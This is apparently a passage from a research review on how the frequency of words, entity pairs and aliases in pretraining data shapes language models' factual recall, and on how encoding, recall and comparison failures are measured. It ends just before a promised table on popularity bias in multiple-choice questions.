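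On all ten benchmarks in the comparison, models scored higher when the words in their training corpus more closely matched the benchmark's. General corpus quality can't explain this pattern, because the best corpus depended on the benchmark. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, produced the best results on science questions, but the older C4 did best on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, and was also the closest match to their words. Almost all the benchmark words appeared in every corpus, but fewer of them were rare in the higher-scoring ones.

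Genre and subject also vary between corpora, so Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment within a single corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how much each improved the match to seven benchmarks, kept the best 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens each time. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose each time they kept a smaller share, by about 14 points per bit. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. In FineWeb-Edu, the slope was about 8 points per bit. Keeping the best-matching 20% of that corpus made the benchmark words about 31% more common and raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9%.

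This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words. Documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary are also likely to share its subjects and style, and the model may have learned from those. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, in which the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. Such scoring is especially sensitive to common wording, which fits a more general theory that models do better when the right output is probable text. It is unknown whether the effect survives the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

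The measure also failed to rank the corpora correctly on BLiMP (grammar), MathQA (arithmetic) and Global-PIQA (common sense in languages other than English). It does not account for word order or combinations, so it cannot show whether a corpus ever mentions two familiar names together.

### Common names in rare pairs

Combinations need their own counts, because two common names can form a rare pair. Édith Piaf and Emma Watson were both born in Paris, so questions about their birthplaces have the same structure and the same answer. In an invented corpus of one million documents, each woman's name appears in 10,000 documents and Paris appears in 50,000. If names were scattered at random, each woman would appear with Paris in about 500 documents (10,000 × 50,000 / 1,000,000). Instead, Piaf appears with Paris in 4,000 documents and Watson in 250. The corpus also includes a few documents that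 mention a little-known poet, and most of them name her home town.

| Pair | Documents with the person | Documents with the place | Documents with both | Expected by chance | Both ÷ expected | Share of the person's documents that name the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piaf, Paris | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 8 | 40% |
| Watson, Paris | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250 | 500 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Poet, home town | 40 | 2,000 | 32 | 0.08 | 400 | 80% |

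Counts of single names can't distinguish Piaf from Watson, so they couldn't explain why a model gave one birthplace correctly and got the other wrong. The joint count could, since Piaf appears with Paris 16 times as often as Watson does. The ratio of actual to expected documents gives a different order. Its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information (PMI), and in base 2 it is 3 for Piaf, −1 for Watson and 8.6 for the poet. The poet has the highest PMI even though the model has only 32 chances to learn her home town. PMI measures how closely two names are associated after adjusting for how often each appears, while the joint count measures how many chances the model had to learn the connection.

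For factual questions, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. On the question set TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both entities and over 55% when about 10,000 did. This trend is strong across groups of questions, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, since it still got many questions with thousands of relevant documents wrong. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also finds that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall in OLMo, across languages and from early in training.

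Counts of the question entity alone or the answer entity alone also correlated with accuracy, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous name didn't seem to help much when it rarely appeared in the same documents as the answer. However, accuracy in this group was probably low throughout, which would leave little variation for any count to explain.

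Measurements inside the OLMo models give mixed evidence on whether joint counts are better predictors than single counts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), joint counts correlated at 0.82 with how well a simple linear formula captured a relation such as a country's currency, against 0.66 and 0.59 for the two single counts. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), which used the newer OLMo 3 7B and a related measure, the answer's own count did better than the joint count (0.57 against 0.46). However, the reported p-values imply only about 28 data points, too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference.

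The clearest evidence separating the effect of rare word pairs from that of rare words comes from image models. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated PMI for pairs of words in 400 million image captions, then generated 200,000 pictures that each showed an object to identify alongside a second object. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. When they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, accuracy was 10 points lower for low-PMI pairings than for high-PMI ones. The gap on the generated pictures was only slightly smaller for the largest version of CLIP (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

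Qu and Xie also found that LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often appear together, regardless of the right answer. A text model that used the same shortcut would do well on true claims about familiar pairs and badly on false ones, so its apparent knowledge would depend on how many of the test's claims were true. Their experiments do not show whether text-only models behave this way.

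### Phrase pairs in factual and reasoning tests

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended joint counts from names to short phrases. They took phrases from each question and its correct answer, used a separate model to find pairs with related meanings, and counted the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases. The tasks were translation into English or other European languages, TriviaQA, MMLU's exam-style questions, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They mainly tested the Pythia models, which have 13 million to 12 billion parameters.

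In models with more than 410 million parameters, performance generally rose with the counts on all four tasks, but the rise means something different in each. For translation, each data point was one of six languages, from Hungarian with the fewest phrase pairs to French with the most, and languages differ in more than their frequency in the Pile. On GSM8K, the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so Wang and colleagues scored how closely the models' written reasoning resembled a reference solution. On MMLU, small models' accuracy fell below 10% at counts of around 150, far worse than guessing among four options. The questions with those counts included more mathematics and reasoning problems, so questions with different counts also differed in kind.

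Wang and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't depend on accuracy. For each phrase pair, they calculated the share of documents with the question phrase that also contain the answer phrase (the last column in the Piaf example). They compared this share with the probability the model assigned to the answer phrase. A high correlation means the model's output follows the statistics of the corpus, which they call distributional memorisation.

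| Task | Correlation between corpus and model | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 at its highest | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning questions | Generally weaker | Falls |
| GSM8K | Not significant | – |
| Translation | Not significant | – |

Even the correlation of 0.35 is modest, leaving almost 90% of the variation in rank unexplained. The contrast between tasks nevertheless suggests that the frequency of word combinations matters more for recalling facts than for reasoning. Wang and colleagues go further and treat the low correlations on reasoning tasks as evidence of generalisation. That is less convincing for GSM8K, because a model that solves almost none of the problems hasn't shown that it generalises. Phrase pairs may also poorly describe what a model needs to learn for mathematics.

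In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the instruction in front of the questions to resemble the training corpus either more or less closely, while the questions stayed the same. OLMo-7B answered 36.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the more familiar wording and 29.8% with the less familiar wording. On GSM8K, the less familiar wording did slightly better, at 3.1% against 2.5%. Each comparison uses only one pair of instructions, so other differences in wording could explain the differences in accuracy.

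### Other reasons accuracy could follow counts

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare things are harder by comparing the answers of five human annotators on a second question set, Natural Questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. But the annotators had the relevant passage in front of them, and articles about rare entities are shorter. The check makes it unlikely that the rare questions were badly worded or confusing, but it doesn't show that the facts were equally easy to learn.

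The effect of a name's rarity is difficult to separate from the effect of its tokenisation, because rare names are often split into several tokens. Numbers have the same problem, since GPT-J's vocabulary has single tokens for some four-digit numbers and splits the rest. Kim and colleagues counted whole words so that these splits would not affect their measure, but their models still processed the text as tokens.

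Names that appear often in training text also come with more related facts. A model that can't produce a politician's nationality directly may infer it from her party or home town, if its training text included those. A similar confound affects *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Model size and the number of published works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality among 16 of the models. But some topics had millions of works and others fewer than 50, so a model had far more possible correct answers on the large topics, however often its training text repeated any one reference. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count of works doesn't separate this effect from the effect of repetition.

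The test questions may be in the corpus. A web page that reprints a trivia question with its answer counts as a document that mentions both entities. Wang and colleagues looked for sequences of 8 and 14 words shared by the Pile and their tests, and found no large overlaps. Kim and colleagues searched samples of their corpora for 13-word sequences from 12 benchmarks. Fewer than 0.3% of items matched in nine of the benchmarks. The highest rate was 11%, for BoolQ in FineWeb-Edu, but BoolQ gives the model the passage, so a copy of the passage in the corpus does not reveal the answer. When they removed the matching documents from DCLM and retrained, 3.4 of the 4.1 points of improvement remained. Verbatim copying therefore explains little of their result, although such searches miss paraphrased questions.

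The counts contain errors too. Kandpal and colleagues read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some. Random errors like these weaken a correlation, so the true relation may be stronger than the measured one. Errors that inflate the counts for certain names, such as counting a famous namesake's documents for an obscure person, could make the measured correlation either too strong or too weak.

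### Removing documents and retraining

Kandpal and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing the training text. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on questions with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

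The deleted text clearly mattered, but its effect is hard to attribute to the pairs alone, because the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, including everything else in those documents about the same entities. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Both models did so badly on long-tail entities that the experiment shows little about the effect of a few extra mentions.

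Full retraining takes too much computation to repeat for every question, so other researchers estimate the effect of documents or counts. Wang and colleagues calculated how much training on a given document would improve a model's prediction of a test answer. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair helped more than documents that contained only the answer phrase, which supports counting combinations, though they sampled only 50 documents per question. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) uses a diagram of which factors influence which to estimate the effect of co-occurrence from existing data. It finds an effect in BERT-like models, an older type that fills in missing words. The estimate's accuracy depends on the diagram, which the researchers based on their own expertise and say may need refinement.

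None of these methods changes how often a single name appears while keeping the rest of the training text the same. Researchers can do that when they write the training data themselves, as some have for small models.

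## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

Counts of training text can't show whether a model answered wrongly because it hadn't stored the fact or because it couldn't recall it. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, to distinguish the two. The strongest models they tested had stored nearly all the facts, even those from rarely read pages, and the accuracy gap between popular and unpopular facts came mostly from recall. The tests exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, because the storage test is much easier to pass.

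### Ten questions per fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts. Each links a subject, which the Wikipedia page mentions first, to an object, which the page mentions later. In the earlier example, the band Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig, is the object.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the page's text up to just before "the Boardwalk club" and has to continue it. In the other, the same passage is followed by a question about where the gig took place, because chatbots are better at answering questions than at continuing documents.

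Four questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig. The other two are reverse questions asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

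and the model passes if g(q) is above 0.5. A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly seven times out of eight and always names the club when asked about the band, but names the band only twice when asked about the club. It has encoded the fact but does not know it.

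The models answer the encoding questions without thinking, so that they have less chance to work out the missing words. They answer the knowledge questions both with and without thinking. The results place each fact in one of five profiles, shown here as percentages of all facts.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
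| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 could not recall 34% of the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26%. Thinking reduced these shares to 12% and 11%. The 13 models in the test included GPT-5.2 but none of the strongest models of December 2026.

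Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models improve more in encoding than in recall. Between the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures rose because the larger model had encoded many more facts that it could then fail to recall. Recall itself also improved a great deal, since the share of encoded facts that the model could not recall even with thinking fell from 90% to 41%.

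The high encoding rates probably don't extend to the most obscure facts. Even the least popular facts in WikiProfile come from English Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training data. A fact that appears only in the minutes of a county council is much less likely to be encoded.

### Popular and unpopular pages

Calderon and colleagues measured the effect of popularity by comparing facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. In the table, the encoding columns give percentages of all facts in each group, and the recall columns give percentages of the encoded facts. The last two columns include facts the model recalled either with or without thinking.

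| Model | Encoded: popular | Encoded: unpopular | Recalled directly: popular | Recalled directly: unpopular | Recalled with thinking allowed: popular | Recalled with thinking allowed: unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.3 | 95.8 | 82.5 | 61.2 | 93.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 77.8 | 52.9 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6 | 83.8 | 73.7 | 51.0 | 88.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 91.8 | 78.7 | 59.2 | 87.3 | 71.3 |
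| Gemma 3 27B | 88.1 | 65.4 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 69.2 | 42.0 |

Without thinking, GPT-5 both encoded and recalled about 77% of the popular facts and 48% of the unpopular ones. Differences in encoding account for roughly 5 points of this 29-point gap, and differences in recall account for the other 24.

The gap between popular and unpopular facts is larger for recall than for encoding partly because the two have different pass marks. Suppose a model passes each question with probability 0.9 for popular facts and 0.8 for unpopular ones, independently of the other questions. It passes at least one of two encoding questions for 99% of popular facts and 96% of unpopular ones, but all four knowledge questions for only 66% and 41%. A 10-point drop on each question therefore produces a 3-point gap in encoding and a 25-point gap in recall, similar to Gemini 3 Pro's gaps of 3.5 and 21.4 points. In practice,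 a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, which weakens the effect, but the encoding test is still easier to pass.

The contrast also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. GPT-5 failed to encode 1.6% of the popular facts and 9.3% of the unpopular ones, almost six times the rate. Of the facts it had encoded, it failed to recall 22% of the popular ones and 47% of the unpopular ones, about twice the rate. Popularity therefore has a larger relative effect on encoding failures, though recall failures prevent far more correct answers.

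The two direct questions give a fairer comparison because they have the same answer as the encoding questions. GPT-5 failed at least one of them for 17% of the facts it had encoded, even though they ran in the same direction as the original text. The failure rate was 35% when it also had to pass the reverse questions, so about half of its recall failures depend on requiring answers in both directions.

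### Whether completing a passage proves storage

A model could complete a passage without having stored the fact, by guessing from clues in the passage. To complete one WikiProfile passage, a model must name the bassist who helped form the band Love and Money. The passage gives the band's city, its founding year and the names of three other members, which could help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the clues evidently don't help a weak model much, but a stronger model may guess better. A useful check would be to test a model on passages about events after its training ended, which it could complete only by guessing.

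A model may also store some facts more weakly than others. A full passage contains many cues, including related names, dates and perhaps the exact wording of the training text, while a short question contains few. If repetition in training strengthens a link such as the one between Oasis and the Boardwalk club, a model may need only one cue to recall a well-known fact but several to recall a rare one. The rare fact would then be weakly stored, rather than fully stored but inaccessible.

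The distinction affects the remedy. In their August 2026 summary of the work, Calderon and colleagues suggest that future gains may come more from better use of what models have already encoded than from bigger models and more data. If rare facts are weakly stored, more training text about them should also help.

The multiple-choice results also have two possible explanations. GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer (74% against 83%) but better when it could choose from four options (91% against 86%). Calderon and colleagues infer that the model has stored the link in both directions but fails to recall it in one. But the options in a reverse question name the possible bands, so a model that has stored only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk club can check each band against the club and pick the right one.

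### How thinking helps recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts rather than infer them, since each WikiProfile fact is a single link that requires no chain of deductions. The model may write down related names and events, which then serve as cues in the same way as the original passage.

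Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It cut GPT-5's recall gap between popular and unpopular facts from 25 points to 14.5. But in Gemma 3 27B, which wrote out its reasoning only because it was prompted to, the gap grew from 24 points to 27.

Even the smaller gap matters when a question needs several facts. With thinking allowed, GPT-5 encoded and recalled about 92% of the popular facts and 72% of the unpopular ones. If a yes-or-no question needs three facts and the model recalls each with these probabilities, the earlier formula gives accuracies of 89% and 69%. That gap of just over 20 points is about as large as the gaps on CoLoTa's questions, and it would arise without any errors of inference. The estimate is probably too high, because an ordinary question requires the model to recall a fact in only one form, not all four.

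### When a model lists everything it knows

The effect of popularity varies by model. *Beyond Questions* asked three models to list every fact they knew about each of 600 entities. It sorted the entities by number of Wikidata statements and measured coverage, the percentage of facts in a reference collection that appeared in a model's list.

| Model | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
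|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |

Llama 4 Scout's coverage hardly changed, but it listed so few of the facts about any group that its coverage of the obscure one could not have been much lower. The prompt probably widened the gap for the other two models. It set an expectation of 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which encouraged shorter lists about obscure entities.

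Coverage also depends on how readily a model answers. In a related test with 500 entities, Claude Opus 4.6's coverage rose from 17% at the lowest reasoning setting to 31% at the highest. At the lowest setting, it returned an empty list for 90 entities, compared with 15 at the highest, and listed about half as many facts per entity. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the setting changed coverage by less than 3 percentage points. Some of the apparent benefit of thinking can therefore come from fewer refusals. This matters less for WikiProfile, which had few non-answers and excludes them from its grades.

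### The same fact with the names exchanged

Researchers can also ask about the same fact in different ways. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He et al., 2025) reports that OLMo 2 13B recognised that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. Both questions contain the same two names, so how often the names appear, separately or together, cannot explain the different answers.

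He and colleagues counted names in Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus associated with the OLMo models, and tested relations that hold in both directions. They asked up to 36 versions of each question, using different combinations of the entities' alternative names, and treated a fact as recognised if the model said "yes" to any version. The table shows the percentage of facts that the larger model, OLMo 2 32B, recognised when the question named the more famous person first and when it named them second.

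| Mentions of the less famous person | Marriage: famous first | Marriage: famous second | Siblings: famous first | Siblings: famous second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 78.6 | 67.5 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 76.8 | 58.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 75.2 | 66.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

The difference shrank as the less famous person became better known, and it disappeared when both people had more than 100,000 mentions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. However, OLMo 2 32B showed little or no difference for pairs of places that share a border. He and colleagues suggest that text usually mentions the famous entity first, so a model learns the fact mainly in that order.

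Because the statements were all true, the results also fit a simpler explanation. A model that answers "yes" more readily when a famous name comes first would seem to recognise more facts in that order, whether or not it had stored them. Questions about made-up marriages and sibling relationships would test this, since such a model would also wrongly answer "yes" to more of them when the famous name came first.

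### The same entity under another name

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, kept the fact and the answer the same and changed only the entity's name. Their dataset, RedirectQA, covers 14,672 facts and takes 15,888 alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. For example, Pythia-12B said that David Guetta was a DJ but that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor.

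All 13 models sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when the name changed. They were most consistent across small spelling differences, such as "J M Coetzee" without the full stops, and least consistent across aliases and abbreviations. In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs of questions, Pythia-12B answered 49% correctly when the question used the title of the Wikipedia article and 34% when it used the alternative name. Switching to the alternative name lost 2,821 correct answers and gained 608.

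This comparison keeps the entity's fame constant, unlike replacing Obama with an obscure politician. But an unfamiliar alias can add a step to the question, since the model must first identify Jack Back as David Guetta. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names meant the same entity, it answered "yes" for only 33% of the pairs that did. The model may be bad at yes-or-no questions, but it may also lack many of these links between names. Spelling differences, which require almost no extra knowledge, have only a small effect, and this fits the explanation that links are missing.

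Nishida and colleagues also counted how often the training text of the Pythia, OLMo 2 and OpenSciRef models mentioned each entity, both under any name and under the name used in the question, and compared these counts with accuracy. For questions that used the article's title, the count for all names still correlated with accuracy after they controlled for the title's count (0.10 to 0.20). When they instead controlled for the count for all names, the title's count had a correlation close to zero or slightly negative. Text that used one name therefore seems to have helped the models answer questions that used another. For questions that used alternative names, each count usually correlated with accuracy even after controlling for the other. All these correlations are weak, and they cover only about one in seven questions, those whose names the researchers could find in the text.

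Changing the name used for an entity seems to matter more than rewording the question. WikiProfile's two versions of each question use different words but mostly the same names, and Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. However, they tested stronger models, which may also handle aliases better.

Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic one, and RABBITS, a dataset from 2024, tests whether models treat the two as equivalent. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) later used it for a different task, assigning standard classification codes to drugs from their product names. Suppose a model told a patient the correct maximum daily dose of paracetamol but gave the wrong one for Panadol, a brand of the same drug. It would have the medical fact but would have failed to connect the two names.

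### Search as a test of the cause

The experiment that connected models to Wikidata for CoLoTa's questions used only the versions about obscure entities. A fuller test would use matched questions about familiar and unfamiliar entities, with and without a search tool. If search closes the accuracy gap, missing facts caused the gap, and WikiProfile's encoding questions can help show whether the model had stored them. If a gap remains, the search may not have returned the fact, or the model may have misread it or failed to combine it with others.

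*Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) studied how search affects entity linking for entities that are rare in different senses. In entity linking, a model identifies the English Wikipedia article that matches a name or phrase in a text. The texts were in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese, and each came with an image. One Japanese text mentions only a "cruise ship", but the photograph shows the name *Diamond Princess* on the hull. The model has to identify an entity, not reason from facts about it, so the results are only indirect evidence about question answering.

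Pengpun and colleagues measured the rarity of entities in 15 ways, including page views, the number of statements in Wikidata and the number of languages with a Wikipedia article on the entity. On average, only 37% of the rarest 5% of entities on one measure were also among the rarest 5% on another. India's 2016 withdrawal of banknotes, for example, has a detailed article but little data in Wikidata. The Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a Pakistani political party, has a thin English article but many links in Wikidata. The best earlier system, Cultural Pangea, identified 81% of all entities correctly, but only 43% of those with the fewest page views and 44% of those with the fewest Wikidata statements. A benchmark that selects obscure entities by page views alone therefore misses many that are just as hard for a model.

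Search helped most with sparsely documented entities. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B, in the version trained to think, in percent.

| Entities | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.2 | 87.9 |
| In the fewest Wikipedia languages | 45.1 | 63.9 |
| With the fewest Wikidata statements | 49.5 | 66.1 |

The gap to the overall score fell from 39 points to 24 for entities in the fewest languages, and from 35 to 22 for those with the fewest statements. Lack of information therefore caused more than a third of each gap. The true share could be larger because search often failed. In 72% of the remaining errors across all entities, the search never found the right entity, so those errors are weak evidence of how well the model uses information it has. In another 23.5%, the model considered the right entity and rejected it. Some of the other errors were only differences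 in how the model wrote the title, since the scoring required an exact match.

Without search, thinking did not help with rare entities. The thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL 8B differed by less than 1.5 points on the sparsely documented groups that Pengpun and colleagues compared. This contrasts with the large gains in WikiProfile, but Qwen3-VL 8B is a small model and may never have stored much about these entities, in which case thinking could not help it recall them.

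Search can also make answers worse. When the ordinary version used a keyword search, its accuracy rose by 8 to 13 points on several sparsely documented groups but fell by 5 points overall. Pengpun and colleagues explain that it searched repeatedly without thinking in between, which filled its prompt with irrelevant results that could override a correct answer from memory. The gap between common and rare entities can therefore narrow partly because a model does worse on the common ones. To test whether missing facts caused a gap, a researcher must measure how much accuracy rises on the unfamiliar questions, not just how much the gap shrinks.

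## Facts a model can recall but does not use or combine

A model that can recall every fact a question needs may still answer it wrongly, because it also has to compare the facts or chain them together. Some of these failures depend on how familiar the entities are. In comparisons, models lean towards the more famous name even when their own figures support the other. Failures to chain two facts seem to depend more on whether the model writes out its steps than on how familiar the names are.

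### Comparing two numbers the model can state

Lehmann and colleagues asked models to compare entities of ten kinds, including rivers by length, buildings by height, chilli peppers by heat and chemical elements by atomic number. For the larger categories, they used the 1,000 or so entities with the most page views. They asked each comparison in 12 forms. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller, and each wording was used with the pair in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked for each entity's value in three wordings and kept the answer the model was most confident in.

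The study used three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons the model gets right. Numerical accuracy is the share it would get right if it compared the two values it gave. Internal consistency is the share in which its choice agrees with those values.

An invented example shows how numerical accuracy, pairwise accuracy and internal consistency can differ. The Rhine is famous and about 1,230 km long. The Irtysh, which flows from China through Kazakhstan into Russia, is less famous and about 4,250 km long. Suppose a model states both lengths correctly, so its numerical accuracy on this pair is 100%. It is also asked which river is longer in three wordings, each with the rivers in both orders. It picks the Irtysh all three times when the Irtysh comes first, but only once when the Rhine comes first. Its pairwise accuracy and internal consistency are both 67%, because two of its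 six answers are wrong and contradict the lengths it can state. If it had instead stated that the Irtysh was 900 km long, picking the Rhine would have been wrong but consistent, and the cause would have been a missing fact.

Across the ten models, numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, and the smallest models barely beat guessing when they compared entities. Better knowledge did not always produce better comparisons. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave more accurate values than some much larger models but chose the right entity less often.

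The method exaggerates the difference somewhat. Each value is the highest-confidence answer of three, and when a response contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth. Pairwise accuracy is an average over all 12 forms, including the questions about the smaller entity, which most models answered less accurately. But these effects can't explain why the wrong choices lean in predictable directions.

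### Fame, order and word association

Lehmann and colleagues looked for three surface cues that might explain the wrong choices: which entity is more popular, which one the prompt names first, and which name is more closely associated with words such as "longest". They estimated this association from word embeddings, as a proxy for how often the words appear together. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that reflect which words occur in similar contexts.

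The cues are hard to separate in ordinary data. Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, and its name often appears near "tallest", so a model that picks it may be relying on its height, its fame or the association. The researchers therefore built a balanced subset. They labelled each prompt with four yes-or-no features: whether the larger entity is the more popular one, whether it comes first, whether word association favours it, and whether the model's own numbers show it as larger. They sampled equally from all 16 combinations, so prompts where fame points to the right answer have the same mix of the other three features as prompts where it points to the wrong one.

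For each feature, they calculated the risk ratio

accuracy when the feature points to the right answer / accuracy when it does not.

A ratio of 1 means that the feature makes no difference. In the Rhine example, fame points to the wrong river. If the model compares the Irtysh with the Nile, which is both more famous and longer (about 6,650 km), fame points to the right one. Suppose the model gets five of six such prompts right. Its accuracy is then 83% when fame helps and 67% when fame misleads, a risk ratio of 1.25. The ratios that Lehmann and colleagues measured were:

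| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Largest of the three cues in every model, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| The model's own numbers | Rises with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |
| Popularity | About 1.1–1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05–1.15 |

The popularity effect is large enough to matter. If a model averages 70% on the balanced subset, a ratio of 1.1 means it scores 73% when fame helps and 67% when fame misleads it. A ratio of 1.25 means it scores 78% and 62%. The ratios are less useful for comparing models because they depend on each model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time when fame misleads it cannot have a ratio above 1.11.

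The order effect is a general weakness unrelated to familiarity, since the names stay the same and only their order changes. A difference in popularity raises accuracy when the more famous entity is the right answer and lowers it when the less famous one is. Replacing a famous river with an obscure one could therefore help or hurt, depending on which of the two is longer. If both rivers are equally obscure, popularity provides no cue. The effect may be larger for truly obscure names, because Lehmann and colleagues drew even their less popular entities from the most viewed ones.

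### When models follow their own numbers

To see how far surface cues could explain the choices, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which entity a language model would pick. Its only inputs were which entity was more popular and which had the stronger word association, though it could also learn a preference for the first or second position. It predicted the smallest language models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. The numbers were the better predictor for larger models, but the cues still predicted many of their choices.

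Lehmann and colleagues then examined cases where a model's numbers and the cues favored different answers, comparing those where the model followed its numbers with those where it followed the cues. In 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two entities' values was about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the model followed its numbers. In 1-billion-parameter models, it was only about 0.04 larger. The larger models also followed their numbers more often when these were accurate and stable across rewordings. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were not selective in this way, which helps explain why they compared entities badly even though they could recall the values.

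Relying on fame can be sensible. If a model's length estimates rank two rivers correctly in 60% of cases, and the more famous river is longer in 65%, the model does better by choosing the more famous one. Fame can predict size because text tends to mention big things more often. Some of the inconsistency may also come from unstable knowledge rather than a failure to use what the model knows. If a model gives a river's length as 900 km in one wording and 1,400 km in another, it has no stable figure for its comparisons to contradict.

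Letting Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters reason in writing before answering raised pairwise accuracy by 5–9 points and internal consistency by almost as much. These gains were smaller than one might expect, since a model that wrote down both values and compared them should have been consistent nearly every time. In a sample of the written reasoning, models often seemed to choose an entity before recalling any numbers, and then produced figures to justify the choice. Others recalled values that differed from those they had given separately, or skipped the reasoning altogether. Fewer than 2% of the responses lacked a usable answer, so the limit of 1,024 tokens was not the main problem.

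These models are small by the standards of December 2026, and a stronger model may retrieve and compare the numbers more reliably. But the result shows that letting a model think before it answers is not enough unless the written steps include the right facts and the answer depends on them.

### Famous wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

A famous wrong option could similarly draw a model away from an answer it knows. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tests this with 12,210 questions from four existing collections. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and a fixed rule selected three of them by their Wikipedia page views. This produced six versions of each question, five with the original right answer and one where the right answer was "None of the above". The table shows the average accuracy of 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

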